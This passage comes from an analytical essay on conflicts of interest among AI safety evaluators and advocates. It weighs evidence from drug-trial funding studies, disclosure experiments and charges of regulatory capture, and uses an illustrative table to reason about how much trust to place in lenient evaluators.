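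A wider variety of advocacy groups would probably help with trust, since a Republican senator may listen to a national security group that has no connection with effective altruism. It would do less to reduce bias, because ten groups with different politics could still depend on the same companies' share prices. Voters who discovered this might feel that someone had tried to hide it from them.

### Drug trials and readers' trust

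Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined earlier studies that compared drug and device research paid for by manufacturers with research that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of 100 studies with other funding reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 industry-funded studies would.

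Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Even with well-run trials, companies can make a drug look better by comparing it with a weak alternative, measuring the outcomes most likely to improve, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The reviewers also found that the conclusions of industry-funded papers agreed less often with the papers' results. Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have reason to test drugs they already expect to work.

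The effect probably runs in the same direction in AI, but its size may differ. A lab publishing research on its own model, or Anthropic paying Accenture, resembles a manufacturer paying for a trial of its own drug. METR's ties are less direct, since it takes no money from labs, and those of a foundation whose donor owns Anthropic shares are less direct still. The Cochrane figures don't measure ties that indirect. On the other hand, a risk assessment relies more on judgement than a drug trial does, and drug trials usually have to specify their main outcome in advance, so an evaluator has more room to be generous without noticing it.

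Researchers have also tested how disclosure affects readers. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied the quality of the trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder.

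The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had (an odds ratio of 0.52). A doctor with a 50% chance of prescribing the drug after a government-funded trial would have had about a 34% chance after an industry-funded one. The doctors also rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous than identical trials with no named funder. The loss of credibility was about as large for excellent trials as for poor ones.

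A legislator's adviser might react to METR's ties the same way. But the doctors had training in reading trials, knew about decades of drug scandals, and could see the funder's name. Most people hear about an AI evaluation from a news story that doesn't mention the funding, so they can't discount the results because of it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were about $1 higher than when they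 didn't know about the incentive.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt free to after giving a warning, or because they wanted to make up for the distrust they expected. An evaluator with a professional reputation has much more to lose than a volunteer in a coin experiment. Still, the result supports Bak-Coleman's demand for rules that bar people with conflicts of interest from an evaluation, in addition to rules that require disclosure.

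### Charges of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He repeated the accusation when Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026.

In a September 2026 post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) extended the accusation to the whole safety community. Bass claims that the Anthropic stock Moskovitz transferred to his foundation, Good Ventures, rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. The foundation supports groups that warn about AI and groups that evaluate it, so Bass concludes that METR can't afford to let Anthropic fail and is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll".

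That conclusion is too strong. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and its published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. A weaker version is true, because the field's largest donor becomes richer when Anthropic does. But a foundation's staff don't personally receive the gain, and they could sell the shares to diversify.

To establish regulatory capture, a critic also has to show that a rule serves the industry. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to the largest developers, so the law spares the startups that Sacks said he was defending. A licensing system that only large labs could afford would instead protect those labs from smaller competitors. Scott Alexander was reluctantly willing to accept that kind of bargain in 2022, so the critics' concern has some basis.

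Cutting ties with the labs might not end the suspicion. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while Ngo worked at OpenAI, argues that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments, prefers to hire people who share its worries, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness, but an outsider would see the same behaviour from people who wanted power for themselves.

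Ngo argues that societies resist groups that appear to be gathering power, even when those groups have good reasons. Ngo's examples are press stories about conspiracies, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and the rise of a movement in favour of open-source AI. Advocates who respond by seeking more control can provoke more resistance. Ngo would rather they informed the public, worked on ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI, and cared more about whether officials are competent than about whether those officials already share their fears.

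A later reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong saw no practical value in it. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought that American politics would polarise almost any prominent issue, however modestly its advocates behaved. If so, humility can do little to protect them. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support both views. Some Republicans attacked the safety community as a front for Anthropic, as Ngo might have expected, while others investigated the labs.

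OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics also fit Ngo's account. A group that avoids every lab can still face questions about some other rich backer, as Encode did about Elon Musk, but it will have an easier time answering them than a group that has taken a lab's money.

### Warnings that go against the speaker's interest

Ties to a lab don't always make a speaker less persuasive. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, 1966) describes a related experiment, in which students read a statement by a convicted criminal about the powers of prosecutors. He was persuasive when he argued that prosecutors should have more power, but had little effect when he argued that they should have less. Students could see a reason for him to lie only in the second case.

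The same logic applies to evaluations. Suppose a model has an even chance of being dangerous, and compare an independent evaluator with one who leans towards the lab. The rates in the first two rows below are invented, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

| | Independent evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a safe model | 90% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Approves a dangerous model | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
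| Chance the model is dangerous if approved | 18% | 34% |
| Chance the model is dangerous if not approved | 89% | 91% |

The danger that remains after an approval is nearly twice as high if the evaluator is lenient rather than independent. But a lenient evaluator's warning is slightly better evidence than an independent evaluator's, because it takes more to make a lenient evaluator object. Anyone who agrees with Gyges about METR should therefore discount METR's agreement that Anthropic's risks were low, but take very seriously its view that the company may have crossed a warning threshold.

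This reasoning fails if the audience thinks the speaker profits from alarm. Bass believes that fear of AI brings money to both Anthropic and its evaluators, so METR's warnings make him suspicious. Senator Moreno's complaint about Amodei's alarmism rests on a similar suspicion.

Lab executives start with little public trust. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. These polls suggest that an executive who says AI is safe will persuade few people, but they don't show that one who says it is dangerous will persuade more. Both polls also came before the labs' calls for a slowdown.

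People who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the companies' critics, either. In the Pew survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The survey didn't cover safety nonprofits, and most Americans probably couldn't name one. An unfamiliar group might do better with a well-known witness whom both sides find hard to dismiss.

Former lab employees may be the most credible witnesses. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so it is hard to claim he was promoting the stock. Amodei, who has not delayed the share sale, has given up much less. He would be more convincing to sceptics if he backed a rule that clearly cost Anthropic more than it cost its rivals.
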